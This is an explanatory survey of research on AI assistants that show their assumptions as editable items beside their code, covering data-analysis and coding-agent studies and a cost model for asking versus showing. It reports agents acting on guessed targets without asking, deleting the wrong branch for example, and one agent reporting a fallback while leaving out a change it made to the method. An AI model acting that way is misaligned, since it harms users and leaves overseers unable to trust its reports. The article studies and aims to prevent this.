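# Showing an AI assistant's assumptions and reasoning in editable form alongside its actions

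## What an editable assumption is and what problem it solves

An editable assumption is a guess that an AI assistant writes out as a separate item, attaches to the code that depends on it, and lets the user change. Assistants that analyse data or write code have to guess because they usually work from short requests that leave details open. For example, an assistant might pick a meaning for an ambiguous word or guess the format of a column, then write code that depends on that guess. In an ordinary chat tool, the user sees the code and the answer and has to infer the guess from them. Researchers in human-computer interaction have built assistants with editable assumptions to address this problem.

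Suppose someone gives an assistant a supermarket's product table and types "Show me the top five highly rated products by Nivea". The assistant may overlook the products sold as "Nivea Men". Gu, Shang and colleagues found in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2024) that Code Interpreter, the data-analysis mode that ChatGPT had in 2023, made this mistake when it got nearly the same request. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues used the Nivea request as one of six tasks in an experiment, described in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024). They had picked and altered the tasks so that an assistant would fail without help, so its failure in all ten trial runs on each of their three prototypes reflects that choice.

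The request takes four steps to answer, and under three of them lies something the assistant takes for granted.

| Step | Assumption | What the data hold |
|---|---|---|
| Load the table | None that matters here | |
| Keep the Nivea rows | The brand column always reads exactly "Nivea" | Sub-brands have names of their own, such as "Nivea Men" |
| Convert the ratings to numbers | The rating column is already numeric | The column needs cleaning before it yields numbers |
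| Sort by rating and take five | Among products with equal ratings, any will do (added for illustration) | Several products may tie for a place |

Kazemitabaar and colleagues recorded the two faults under the filter and the conversion. The assumption about ties is an addition, but a plausible one. In a study by Gu and colleagues, an analyst checking a similar request noticed that more than five products in the original table had a rating of 5.

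None of this necessarily stops the code from running. A filter that keeps only rows where the brand equals "Nivea" runs without an error but returns too few rows. If a rating cell contains words as well as a number, converting it to a number may leave it blank, and the product drops out of the ranking. The user gets five real Nivea products in a sensible-looking order, with no sign that a better-rated one is missing.

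If the assumption were editable, the assistant would show the line "every Nivea product has the brand name Nivea" next to the filter. A user who knows the shop could change it to "brand names that begin with Nivea count as Nivea". The assistant would then rewrite the filter and whatever depends on it.

### The terms

An assumption is something the assistant takes to be true about the data, the code or the user's wishes when the request doesn't settle it. For example, the assistant might assume that the brand column always reads "Nivea", which is about the data, or that the user would want the sub-brands included, which is about the user's wishes. An action is what the assistant does based on an assumption. It is usually a piece of code or a change to a file, such as the line that filters by brand in the example.

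The plan is the list of steps the assistant proposes before carrying them out. A plan can be sound even if it relies on a false assumption. For the Nivea request, an expert would draw up the same four steps, and a user could approve them without checking the brand names.

A stated assumption is one the assistant writes out as a separate item. Stated assumptions are editable only if the user can change, add or delete them and doing so affects the later steps. Assumptions in a bulleted list that the user can read but not alter are stated but not editable.

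Steering is the user's effort to move the assistant towards the result they want, and verification is their effort to find out whether its work and assumptions are right. Noticing that the list contains nothing from Nivea Men is verification, and telling the assistant to include the brand is steering. Kazemitabaar and colleagues count the search for incorrect assumptions as part of verification, which makes sense because users have to suspect an assumption is wrong before they can correct it.

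A list of assumptions is easy to confuse with a reasoning trace, the running text a model produces while working towards an answer. Developers often prompt models to produce such text because it helps the models break a task into parts. In a trace for the Nivea request, the remark that the brand column looks clean might appear between a comment on column names and an abandoned idea about averaging. The user has to find this assumption, recognise it as a choice, and guess which line of code depends on it. A list written for the user saves them this work, and it can leave out the abandoned idea because no code depends on it.

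An explanation given afterwards describes code that already exists. For example, it might say that the code keeps the rows where the brand is Nivea, sorts them by rating and returns five. That description can be accurate even when the answer is wrong. In an ordinary chat tool, editing the explanation also doesn't change the code. And people may not read it. In *Conversational Challenges in AI-Powered Data Science*, Chopra, Singha and colleagues (2023) watched 14 professional data scientists work with ChatGPT. Whenever a reply contained code, all of them skipped the explanation and copied the code.

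### What users ran into with the chat tools of 2023

The data scientists in that study used the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, which had no information about their data except what they pasted into the conversation. They worked on a table of emergency calls in New York. All 14 had to correct or reword a prompt at some point because ChatGPT had made an unexpected assumption about the data. Three asked it to convert a column of dates and got code for the wrong date format. That assumption did little harm because the code stopped with an error message, and ChatGPT produced working code once it was given the message or a sample date.

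A column that combined borough, dispatch area and postcode caused a less visible problem because some rows had no postcode. When the generated code could handle these rows, it ran without an error and left gaps in the new postcode column. Chopra and colleagues list eleven participants who never noticed the gaps. Participants spent less than a tenth of their time checking code and well over half writing prompts. They had relied on error messages for some of their checking, and the missing postcodes produced none in these cases.

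The formative study that Kazemitabaar and colleagues ran before designing their own prototypes suggests that the problem remains even when ChatGPT can see the data. The 15 participants, who all regularly analysed data in Python, used ChatGPT with a plugin called Noteable, which let it run code on an uploaded dataset and read the output. Each had about an hour for one of four tasks: cleaning a survey on food choices, merging and plotting five years of national happiness scores, extracting insights from Airbnb listings, or training a model to predict heart disease.

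The participants wrote 301 prompts. The researchers classed 106 (35%) as steering, and in 36 the participant corrected an assumption the AI had made. One participant, for instance, had to point out that a row could belong to several classes, not just the closest one. In another 57 prompts, participants tried to verify something, such as whether the USA was missing from the source files or only from the maps. In 21, the participant asked for an explanation of the code or its logic.

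Roughly a third of the steering, then, went into repairing assumptions. That figure counts only the assumptions that participants caught, so it misses those like the one about "Nivea", which produce a plausible answer and don't lead to a correcting prompt. The participants were also few and came from the researchers' own institute, so the proportions are best treated as rough estimates.

Assumptions were hard to catch in the study partly because the AI's replies were long. A reply contained an average of 24 lines of code, with a maximum of 152, plus an average of 134 words interpreting the output. A conversation included about 20 messages from the AI in a single thread, so an early assumption could be far up the page by the time its effects showed. Participants tried to infer what the AI had assumed by reading its code, then wrote follow-up prompts to correct it. They lost track of what had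 accumulated in the conversation and asked for an undo button. Without one, one participant told ChatGPT to "undo the last step" and another told it to ignore the earlier cleaning and start from scratch. Kazemitabaar and colleagues concluded that an assistant should show each assumption separately from its code and let the user edit it there. They also wanted such an edit to update only the relevant parts, whereas a follow-up prompt adds another reply to the thread.

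Gu and colleagues studied how people check an AI assistant's data analysis. They recruited 22 analysts at a large software company, 13 of whom were at most somewhat comfortable with programming. Each analyst reviewed work that an imaginary intern had obtained from an AI assistant. The replies were real output from Code Interpreter, and most contained an error. The analysts could see the explanation and the code, and sort and filter the data tables at each stage, but they could not send the assistant further prompts.

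In 41 of the 52 reviews, the analysts began with the procedure, reading what the AI had done and often glancing at the tables for support. They tended to move to the data once they had noticed an issue but not yet settled it, doing so in 17 of 31 such cases. In the Nivea task, for example, one analyst saw that the answer did not account for Nivea Men, then filtered the original table by brand and looked through individual products. All four analysts who had this task noticed some problem with it, but they had good tools for finding problems, and a warm-up task had just shown them that the assistant made mistakes.

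Starting from the procedure has a weakness, which appeared in another task, where the assistant had to count the items bought in November that customers had returned. It counted units, but the intended answer was the number of different products. One analyst looked through the original data, used the assistant's explanation and code to form an expectation of the result, and approved the result when it matched. Because the analyst had adopted the assistant's reading of "items" along with its explanation, this check could not catch the mistake.

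Gu and colleagues also observed that participants often noticed errors faster where the AI had clearly stated its assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, Code Interpreter wrote out its incorrect assumption that a column named "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year, which gave the analysts a specific claim to check against the table. This is encouraging but weak evidence that stating assumptions helps. The researchers did not vary whether the assumptions were stated, and the tasks differed in other ways that could have made some errors easier to spot.

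These studies tested older chat tools, so their numbers are weak evidence of how often a current assistant guesses wrong. The case for showing assumptions does not depend on those numbers. Gu and colleagues argue that some misreadings will persist with any model, because people write brief prompts that fit more than one intention. A more careful assistant would list the brand names before filtering and find Nivea Men without help. It would still have to assume whether the user wants those products in the answer, because the table does not contain that information.

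### Editing a description of each step

Before anyone built editable assumptions, several groups had let users edit a plain-language description of the code a model generated. In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) made a spreadsheet add-in for people with little or no training in programming. The user types a query, a model turns it into Python, and the add-in runs the Python without displaying it. A rule-based program then translates the code back into a series of short steps, which the user can edit and send as the next query. Liu and colleagues call the method grounded abstraction matching because the wording the user learns from is based on code the system generated.

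In Liu and colleagues' worked example, a journalist asks for the average mission length of each astronaut in a table. One of the steps the system returns divides the hours in space by the number of times "STS" occurs in the missions column. Some missions have no "STS" in their names, so some cells come out empty. The journalist rewrites the step to count the commas between missions and add one, and the next result is right. When Liu and colleagues fed unedited steps back into the system, they got the same output about 85% of the time, so in roughly one case in seven the steps did not reproduce the computation they described.

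*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Its system, STEPS, splits a generated query into clauses, puts them in the order in which the database executes them, and uses fixed rules to describe each one. If the user edits one description, STEPS regenerates that clause and keeps the others. In the study, 24 participants had ten minutes with each of three tools. On average, they solved 5.7 tasks correctly with STEPS, 3.5 with a tool that offered corrections in drop-down menus, and 1.7 with one that used yes-or-no questions.

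Accuracy rose further, to 98%, with a simulated user that had the right query and so found every error and worded every correction properly. Real participants, who had to find the errors themselves, got 86% of their completed tasks right. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so they are not strictly comparable.

In *CoLadder* (Yen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a system for experienced programmers, the user writes the descriptions first, as a tree of short prompts with a goal at the top and subtasks below. Each prompt is linked to its own segment of code, and editing or moving the prompt changes that code. A "List Steps" command works in the opposite direction, summarising generated code as new prompts further down the tree. In a study with 12 programmers, Yen and colleagues found that the tree helped participants set out what they wanted and check the code against it.

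Kazemitabaar and colleagues object that all three systems hide how and why the AI arrived at the code, so users still have to infer its reasoning from the output. In the astronaut example, this was not a handicap, because the faulty assumption about "STS" was visible in the code and so appeared in the description. The Nivea filter would also be visible, in a step such as "keep rows where brand is Nivea", but a user would have to know about the sub-brands to notice the problem.

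The ratings are the harder case because the assistant assumes that the column is already numeric and so writes no code to clean it. A description of the code therefore has no cleaning step for the user to edit. Liu and colleagues use their steps to teach the user how to phrase a request, and they expressly leave aside why the model produced one output and not another.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues grant that this may be acceptable for a short spreadsheet formula or database query, which a user can take in all at once. They doubt that it would work for longer analysis scripts. Their own prototypes, Stepwise and Phasewise, show the assumptions before generating the code that depends on them.

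## Getting the assistant to state its assumptions, and choosing which to show

An assistant can show an assumption only once it has written it out, and ordinary code generation doesn't produce a list of assumptions. A developer can get one by having the model state its assumptions before it codes, reread a finished plan for unstated premises, extract assumptions from finished code, or record ambiguities during a long run. All of these methods miss some assumptions, and they can turn up more than a user would want to read, so the developer has to decide which to show, which to turn into questions and which to leave out.

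### Stating assumptions before the code

In Stepwise and Phasewise, Kazemitabaar and colleagues had the model write its assumptions first. When the user selects a dataset, a program summarises it, with sample values from every column, and passes the summary to the model (GPT-4 Turbo) along with the request. Phasewise prompts the model to pick the columns relevant to the request and list assumptions about each one. Every line must follow a fixed template of an assumption, a dash, and the action that goes with it. For the Nivea request, a line might read "some ratings contain words – extract the number before sorting". Phasewise also prompts the model to mark column names and variables, which the interface highlights to make editing quicker.

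The template has to be strict because a program splits the output into separate items. Kazemitabaar and colleagues dropped worked examples, a common way to enforce a format, from the prompt because they would make the model overfit, and the tool has to handle any dataset. In informal trials, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo followed a template that specified the layout and very little of the content.

A list written at this point can only reflect what the model has been shown. If the sample values for the brand column include "Nivea" but not "Nivea Men", nothing in the summary suggests that the brand name is a problem. The list also leaves out choices the model makes later, while writing the code, such as how to break ties between equal ratings. Stepwise reduces this second problem by writing new assumptions for each step after the code for the previous step has run.

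### Rereading a finished plan

Once a model has written a plan, it can search the plan for hidden premises. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) used this method in a tool for reviewing the plans of coding agents, assistants that read a project's files, run commands and change code with little supervision. The agent first researches the project and drafts a plan. Then, in an "extraction pass", it rereads the whole draft for premises that it used but did not state.

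The agent must also label the support for each assumption as evidence in the project's files, a named outside source, a check the agent plans to run, or nothing beyond the agent's own assertion. If the files don't support an assumption, the agent has to link it to a check or write down what would happen if it were false. A reviewer with little time can then start with the unsupported assumptions that would do the most damage if false.

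Some premises depend on facts the agent cannot look up. One of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed described a plan that a network constraint, documented deep in another team's wiki, made impossible. Another said that some constraints exist only "in someone's head". Waypoint therefore has the agent list the sources it could not reach. If the wiki is on that list, the reviewer knows where a missing constraint might be, even though the agent could not state it.

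When the model rereads its own draft, it may again leave out premises that it treated as too obvious to mention. Rereading the plan also can't catch the new choices the agent will make when it turns the plan into code.

### Extracting assumptions from finished code

Finished code reflects all the choices the model made, including the late ones. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) extracts these choices as a list of assumptions, links each one to lines of code, and rewrites those lines if the user changes the assumption. Wu says the same step generates both the code and the list, but in the published algorithm the model receives the request and the finished code, then extracts the assumptions in a separate call.

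Wu calls an assumption implicit if the request does not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and some alternative would also satisfy the request but lead to meaningfully different code. Wu counts two versions of the code as meaningfully different if they behave differently on at least one input that the request allows.

Wu sorts the assumptions into six categories. The examples below come from Wu's discussion of a function that finds two numbers with a given sum, a login system, and functions that take a list.

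| Category | Example of an assumption | Share of tasks with at least one | Number in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | The list is never empty | 86% | 203 |
| Error policy | If no pair has the right sum, the function should return an empty list | 81% | 166 |
| Performance | Extra memory is a fair price for a faster search | 76% | 151 |
| Data format | The user wants the positions of the two numbers, not the numbers | 75% | 143 |
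| Persistence | Login sessions can disappear when the program stops | 4% | 8 |
| Security | MD5, a weak hashing method, is good enough for passwords | 3% | 5 |

The performance category does not fit the definition well. A slow search and a fast one return the same answer, so they differ only if running time counts as behaviour. Many users with small data sets would not want to read about such a choice.

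AssumptionMiner extracts the assumptions by giving the model the request and the code and telling it to act as an expert auditor. The model must first list every design decision that the request did not require, with at least one realistic alternative for each. It then turns each decision into a record with a category, a description, a reason, the alternatives, a confidence score and a severity of low, medium or high. The model gives the reason after the code is written, so it may not be what led to the decision.

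#### The benchmark and its reference list

Wu tested the system on 180 short Python tasks with ambiguous or incomplete requests. Thirty were new, and 150 came from HumanEval and MBPP, two widely used sets of programming exercises. Although the code averaged about 11 lines per task, the reference list had 676 assumptions in all, with an average of 3.8 per task and at least two for every task.

GPT-4o generated the reference list using the same prompt as AssumptionMiner. A program then checked the format and removed duplicates. Humans reviewed the list only for the 30 new tasks. Two developers, one an author of the paper, each spent about four hours judging GPT-4o's 111 assumptions for these tasks. They agreed that 110 were valid and chose the same category for 88%. After discussing their disagreements, they removed two assumptions, leaving 109, and corrected eight categories.

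This review is evidence that the listed assumptions are real. It is much weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the developers judged the listed items and did not search the code for others. If GPT-4o missed an assumption, the benchmark doesn't penalise a model for missing it too.

#### Scores for extraction

Wu reports recall, the share of the reference list that a model found, and precision, the share of the model's list that matched the reference. The F1 score combines the two and ranges from 0 to 1. Under the lenient rule, an extracted assumption matches if it belongs to the same category as an assumption on the task's reference list that hasn't already been matched. Under the strict rule, the two descriptions must also be similar enough in meaning to refer to the same decision, as measured by a program that compares sentences.

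| Method | Recall (lenient) | Precision (lenient) | F1 (lenient) | F1 (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comments in the code, without a model | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 32B and DeepSeek combined | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

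The strict score matters more to a user, who needs to see the actual decision, not just another of the same kind. GPT-4o's high scores are hard to interpret because it was compared with its own list. The published figures imply that the larger Qwen model named about 430 of the 676 decisions under the strict rule, so the user would never have seen more than a third of the reference list.

Models tended to miss assumptions that no name in the code revealed. For example, the line `users = {}` stores all user accounts in memory, so they vanish when the program stops, but no word in it refers to storage. Models also reported assumptions that the code did not contain, such as a one-hour expiry time for login tokens. For security assumptions, where an unnoticed mistake could do the most harm, the three larger models had a lenient F1 of only about 0.5. This figure is rough because the benchmark has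 just five such assumptions.

#### Tracing assumptions to code and revising them

AssumptionMiner finds the lines that depend on an assumption by taking keywords from the assumption's description and alternatives and searching for them in parts of the code that suit the assumption's category. It then uses the code's structure to narrow the match. Wu tested this on the 109 assumptions that the developers had checked. A link counted as correct if the lines it shared with the reference made up at least half of all the lines in either.

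By this measure, AssumptionMiner got 57% of the links right and plain keyword matching got 61%, although AssumptionMiner's matches were tighter on average. Asking Qwen 32B to find the lines raised the figure to 64%, which still left more than a third of the links leading to the wrong lines or to a region of the wrong size. The test also started from checked descriptions, whereas in real use any extraction errors would add to the tracing errors.

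To test revision, Wu replaced the most severe assumption in each task with the first alternative listed in its record. GPT-4o then rewrote only the linked lines, given five lines of context on either side. Wu compared the result with three other ways of making the same change.

| Way of making the change | Amount of code changed (0 to 1) | Code that compiled |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting only the linked lines (AssumptionMiner) | 0.24 | 83% |
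| Giving the model all the code and asking for an edit | 0.31 | 100% |
| Generating the function again | 0.55 | 100% |
| Rewriting the request and starting over | 0.57 | 100% |

AssumptionMiner changed the least code, but in one task out of six the result did not compile. Most of these failures happened because changing one assumption affected code that belonged to another. In the login system, switching from MD5 to a safer method also affected the code for rejecting a wrong password, which AssumptionMiner had linked to a separate assumption and left unchanged. For programs this short, asking the model to edit the whole file looks like the better default, since it changed only slightly more code and the result always compiled. Wu checked only whether the new code compiled, not whether it did what the revised assumption required.

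The models in these tests are well behind those available in late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current model would find. Research on long-running agents provides better evidence on newer models.

### Recording ambiguities during a long run

An agent that works for an hour may meet an ambiguity that nobody could have foreseen from the request. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds a review system to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to record such ambiguities. After Codex reads a plan it intends to carry out, the system prompts it to check whether the plan settles the goal, the criteria for success and the changes Codex may make. Codex records any important choice the plan leaves open and asks the user about it before doing work that depends on the answer. The record persists through the conversation, and any entry in it triggers another review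 before Codex reports its results.

One test task was to choose the best setting for a classifier. The plan mentioned accuracy and recall, but not which mattered more. One setting gave 70% accuracy and 100% recall, and the other gave 80% accuracy and 33% recall. Without the review system, Codex assumed that accuracy mattered more, delivered the second setting and explained its assumption afterwards. With the system, it recorded that the priority was missing and asked the user, who chose accuracy, as Codex would have assumed. Without the question, a user who cared more about recall would have received a setting that missed two-thirds of the positive cases.

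In another task, the ambiguity arose only after a permission error. Codex was comparing a new search method with saved results from an older one, and the error forced it to run the problems one after another. The fallback code used a single stream of random numbers for all the problems, whereas the saved results had used a separate stream for each. Without the review system, Codex reported the fallback but not the change in randomisation. With it, Codex found the change, restored the separate streams and ran the comparison again. A list written at the start could not have included the assumption that the fallback was equivalent.

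Sun and colleagues ran five such tasks, once with the review system and once without. They had adapted the tasks from known failures, so the cases illustrate how the method works but don't show how often it helps. The log also contains only what the agent recognises as ambiguous. If it overlooks an ambiguity mid-run, the next scheduled check is the review at the end, when other work may already depend on the guess.

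Sun and colleagues measured this kind of recognition in a separate benchmark, in which eight models from 2026 acted as monitors, reading an agent's work and picking out the choices that the user should check. For one part of the benchmark, they deleted 484 requirements from the documents of 100 programming tasks but left the code that implemented them in place. They labelled a requirement "must ask" if leaving it open could substantially change the task, and "worth asking" if the choice still mattered but was more local or easier to revise.

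The monitor had to identify important choices in the code that no longer had any basis in the document. F1 scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.49 when the models read the material directly, and from 0.22 to 0.56 when a program first grouped related evidence for them. Seven of the eight models scored higher with the grouping, and one scored slightly lower. The scores are not comparable with Wu's because these tasks involve whole repositories, and the models ran with their reasoning switched off or set low. The results still suggest that newer models will miss some assumptions when listing them.

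Sun and colleagues traced the failures of three models that had the grouped evidence and found that in 74% to 81% of cases, the model had read the relevant code but failed to identify the choice or describe it fully. Giving a model more context would not necessarily fix these gaps.

Monitors also raised false alarms. A test based on real coding sessions included 50 sessions that contained a decision worth disclosing and 50 that did not. With grouped evidence, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the sessions with such a decision and 16% of those without, while GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%. If, say, one session in ten contained such a decision, GLM-5.3 would raise nearly three false alarms for every correct one, and GPT-5.6 Luna about eight.

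### How often agents guess when an instruction is incomplete

An assistant that recognises an ambiguity may still act without mentioning it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents act on incomplete instructions. Its benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 types of task involved in releasing and running software, such as deleting old branches, restarting a service or silencing an alert. Each is based on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool.

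Ji and colleagues wrote a fully explicit instruction for each task and derived 31 variants from it, for a total of 2,208 instructions. The variants differ in how clearly they state the intended action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared or live system. The files, tools and correct action stay the same. After each run, a program compares the system before and after to check whether the agent changed the wrong thing or did more than it should have.

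The researchers tested five combinations of agent and model, all with confirmation prompts switched off. Depending on the combination, the agent overstepped in 27% to 46% of all runs, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which it acted. The abstract gives the second range as a share of runs, which makes it sound as if agents overstepped in most runs.

Vague targets caused the most trouble. In runs where agents acted, they acted on the wrong target about 10% of the time when the instruction named it exactly, and 75% of the time when the description was vaguest, such as "the old one" where several objects fitted. In the logs, agents picked a plausible object from the context and acted on it without checking which one the user meant.

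Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would reach a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). The runs tested only two levels of danger, signalled only by the wording of the instruction, but the difference was small in all five combinations.

Agents asked the user a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. Much of this variation came from the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in two agents, and DeepSeek-v4 hardly ever did. The software around the model also mattered, as the same small OpenAI model asked in 32% of runs in Codex but 11% in OpenCode, an open-source agent. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit tool for it, though they did not test this separately.

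The benchmark scores only actions, so an agent may have mentioned some of its guesses in its final message, but by then the branch was already gone. When an action is hard to undo, the agent has to show the user its assumption before acting on it. Ji and colleagues tested small or older models with no human approval, so their figures don't predict how often a current agent would overstep in ordinary use.

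### Getting the assistant to ask

Wu summarises several ways to make assistants ask clarifying questions where they would otherwise guess. ClarifyGPT looks for inconsistencies in the code a model generates for a request and asks about the ambiguity behind them. ClarifyCoder trains the model to prefer asking over answering. TiCoder proposes tests for the user to confirm or reject. Wu and a colleague built HumanEvalComm, a benchmark of requests with missing, ambiguous or inconsistent requirements, and found that models usually wrote code when they should have asked.

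In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) separated deciding whether to ask a question from writing it. They trained a small classifier to judge how clear a request is and a small language model to write questions about unclear ones. The classifier judges the request again after each answer. Once the request is clear enough, or the system reaches its limit on rounds of questions, another model writes the code.

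In their example, a programmer submits an unfinished function that should fetch a user's data. The assistant asks which data to return and what to do if the request fails. The programmer answers only the first question, and the classifier accepts that as clear enough. The final code returns an error message on failure, a behavior the assistant assumed because its second question went unanswered. An assistant that asks questions therefore still needs a way to show what it assumed.

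Darji and Lutellier had computing students compare their system with an untrained version of the same small model on 100 unclear requests. The students preferred the trained model's questions for precision and focus in 68% of cases, and its final answers on the same criterion in 82%. The researchers had chosen requests that needed clarification, so these results do not show how often the assistant would interrupt someone whose request was clear.

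*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming assistant in which one agent reads the project and asks questions about the design before another agent writes the code. In pilot studies, too many questions at once overwhelmed people and too few left them waiting, so Kasibatla and colleagues settled on five at a time. They also replaced open questions with yes-or-no ones, to which the user can add a comment. In the main study, 4 of the 14 participants still found some questions irrelevant, and one described them at different moments as "too detailed" and "too obvious".

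Wu also objects that questions asked in advance concern what might matter, not what the model went on to decide. In a preliminary test on the 30 new tasks, a prompt that generated clarifying questions had an F1 score of 0.37, compared with 0.59 for the AssumptionMiner prompt. That comparison favours extraction because the reference list consists of choices found in finished code, so a good question about something the code handled correctly would earn no credit.

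### Asking, showing or staying silent

Questions and stated assumptions both take up the user's time, so an assistant needs a rule for when they are worth it. Eric Horvitz proposed the basis for one in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was a program that read a person's email, estimated how likely they were to want help scheduling a meeting, and compared the expected value of going ahead, asking first and doing nothing. An assistant can use the same reasoning to decide which assumptions to show.

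Let *p* be the chance that an assumption is wrong and *L* the cost if it stands. If the assistant shows the assumption, the user spends *c* reading it and has a chance *q* of correcting it if it is wrong. Showing it therefore saves *pqL* on average, and it is worthwhile if

*pqL* > *c*.

If the assistant asks a question instead, the user has to stop and answer, which costs *k*. The chance of a correction rises to *q′*, because the user can't simply skip the item. Asking is better than showing if the extra corrections are worth more than the extra time:

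*p*(*q′* − *q*)*L* > *k* − *c*.

Asking must also be better than staying silent, which requires *pq′L* > *k*.

The three cases below use made-up numbers, with all times in minutes. In each case, a user corrects 40% of the wrong assumptions they are shown and 90% of those they are asked about (*q* = 0.4 and *q′* = 0.9). Reading an assumption takes half a minute and answering a question takes two minutes (*c* = 0.5 and *k* = 2).

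| Assumption | *p* | *L* | Net gain from showing | Net gain from asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nivea" excludes Nivea Men, in a report that would take an hour to redo | 0.3 | 60 | 0.3 × 0.4 × 60 − 0.5 = 6.7 | 0.3 × 0.9 × 60 − 2 = 14.2 | Ask |
| All the ratings use the same five-point scale | 0.05 | 30 | 0.05 × 0.4 × 30 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.05 × 0.9 × 30 − 2 = −0.65 | Show |
| The products can appear in a plain table | 0.02 | 5 | 0.02 × 0.4 × 5 − 0.5 = −0.46 | 0.02 × 0.9 × 5 − 2 = −1.91 | Stay silent |

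With these values, the choice depends only on *pL*, the expected loss from leaving the assumption alone. The assistant should stay silent if *pL* is below 1.25 minutes, show the assumption if it is between 1.25 and 3, and ask if it is higher. A serious mistake therefore justifies a question even when it is unlikely. If a wrong guess would waste ten hours, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.5%. By contrast, the agents in UnderspecBench barely changed their behaviour when a mistake would do more damage, though they did ask more often as the target became less certain.

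The result is sensitive to *q*, the chance that a user who sees a wrong assumption corrects it. In the second case, showing stops being worthwhile if *q* falls below one-third. If it falls below 22.5%, showing is never the best choice at these costs, and the assistant should either ask or stay silent. A *q* that low is plausible for some designs, given that the data scientists in the study by Chopra and colleagues skipped ChatGPT's explanations.

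The other quantities are hard to estimate too. AssumptionMiner's confidence score reflects how sure the model is that it has extracted a real assumption, which is different from *p*. For example, the score can be high for the assumption that the code uses MD5 even when the model cannot predict whether the user would accept MD5. The severity rating is closer to *L*, as is the distinction Sun and colleagues draw between choices an assistant must ask about and those worth asking about. Waypoint's labels help with both *p* and *L*, since an unsupported assumption is more likely to be wrong and the agent may have to write down what would happen if it were.

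An assistant can often reduce *p* without involving the user, for example by listing the brand names before it filters. Waypoint's instructions have the agent search the project first and ask only about choices it can't resolve there.

The rule also treats each assumption separately, but users see them in a list. Reading the tenth item may take more attention than reading the first, and a list full of trivial or false items could make users less likely to notice the one that matters. A longer list can therefore raise *c* and lower *q* for everything on it. An assistant should start with the assumptions that have the highest expected loss and stop when adding another would make the rest less useful.

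## Arranging assumptions beside the steps that rest on them

After choosing which assumptions to show, a designer has to decide where to put them and how users will move between them and the code that depends on them. A user may want to go from an assumption, such as "every rating is a number", to the code that relies on it, or from a line of code, such as one that sorts products, to the assumptions behind it. Both are easier if the assistant stores each assumption as a record with separate fields.

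### The record for one assumption

Here is such a record for the rating column in the Nivea task. The entries are made up for illustration.

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A2 | Code, tests and comments can refer to the assumption even if its wording changes |
| Text | Every cell in the rating column is already a number | The user has a specific claim to judge |
| Evidence | The sample values in the data summary; no check of the full column | The user can tell how far to trust the claim |
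| Dependent steps | Converting the ratings (step 3) and, through it, the sort (step 4) | The user knows which results are in doubt if the claim is wrong |
| If false | Cells containing words turn blank, and those products drop out of the ranking without an error | The user can tell whether the claim is worth checking |
| Status | Unchecked | The user can tell what still needs attention |

The assistant can settle this assumption without the user by trying to convert every cell and counting the failures. If any cells fail, it marks A2 as false and adds a cleaning step. But only the user can settle whether Nivea Men counts, so the assistant should not change the status of the brand name record on its own.

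The status field needs more than two values. If it offers only "accepted" and "rejected", an assumption the user approved looks the same as one the user never read. An assumption that passed a check also needs its own value, because the check may have covered only part of the data.

### One subgoal at a time, or the whole task at once

Kazemitabaar and colleagues built Stepwise and Phasewise to show the same kind of assumption in two different places. Stepwise looks like a computational notebook, with blocks of code alternating with their output. It divides the task into subgoals and prompts the model to give each a single objective, such as cleaning a column, filtering rows or drawing a plot. The first subgoal loads the data. Each later one has a short description, a list of assumptions paired with actions, and then the code. The user can edit, add, delete or reorder the pairs before asking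 for the code. Stepwise runs the code immediately and shows the output and variables before proposing the next subgoal.

In the Nivea task, the user would see the assumption about brand names directly above the filter. They could look through the filtered rows before reaching the assumption about ratings, which would appear above the conversion. This keeps each decision small but hides later ones, so the user wouldn't see the choice of how to break ties until the last step.

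Phasewise shows the assumptions for the whole task before it writes any plan or code. They appear under the relevant columns and cover things like data type, units and format consistency. The user can remove a column or add one that the model missed. A separate block holds assumptions about the output, and the rule about ties would fit naturally there. Once the user has finished with the assumptions, Phasewise writes a plan in plain language, with checkboxes for optional steps, and then generates code for the whole task.

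Grouping by column puts the assumptions close to the evidence. The user can open summary statistics for any column and, for categorical columns, a table of how often sample values occur. If "Nivea Men" is among those values, the user can see it beside the assumption that excludes it. The assumptions are farther from the code. An assumption about ratings appears under the rating column, but the line that uses it is somewhere in a single block of code two stages later.

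Both systems also have a side panel where the user can query the data in plain language without adding to the main analysis. In Phasewise, the panel is available beside the assumptions, so a user could ask for every brand name containing "Nivea" before approving anything. In Stepwise, the queries start from a block of code, so the user can check an assumption this way only after some code has run.

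### Decisions and plans for larger programs

When a coding agent changes a dozen files to add one feature, an assumption about that feature may affect all of them, so the assumption no longer has one obvious place above the code. Aporia and Waypoint therefore collect assumptions in a separate list or document and link them to the code in other ways.

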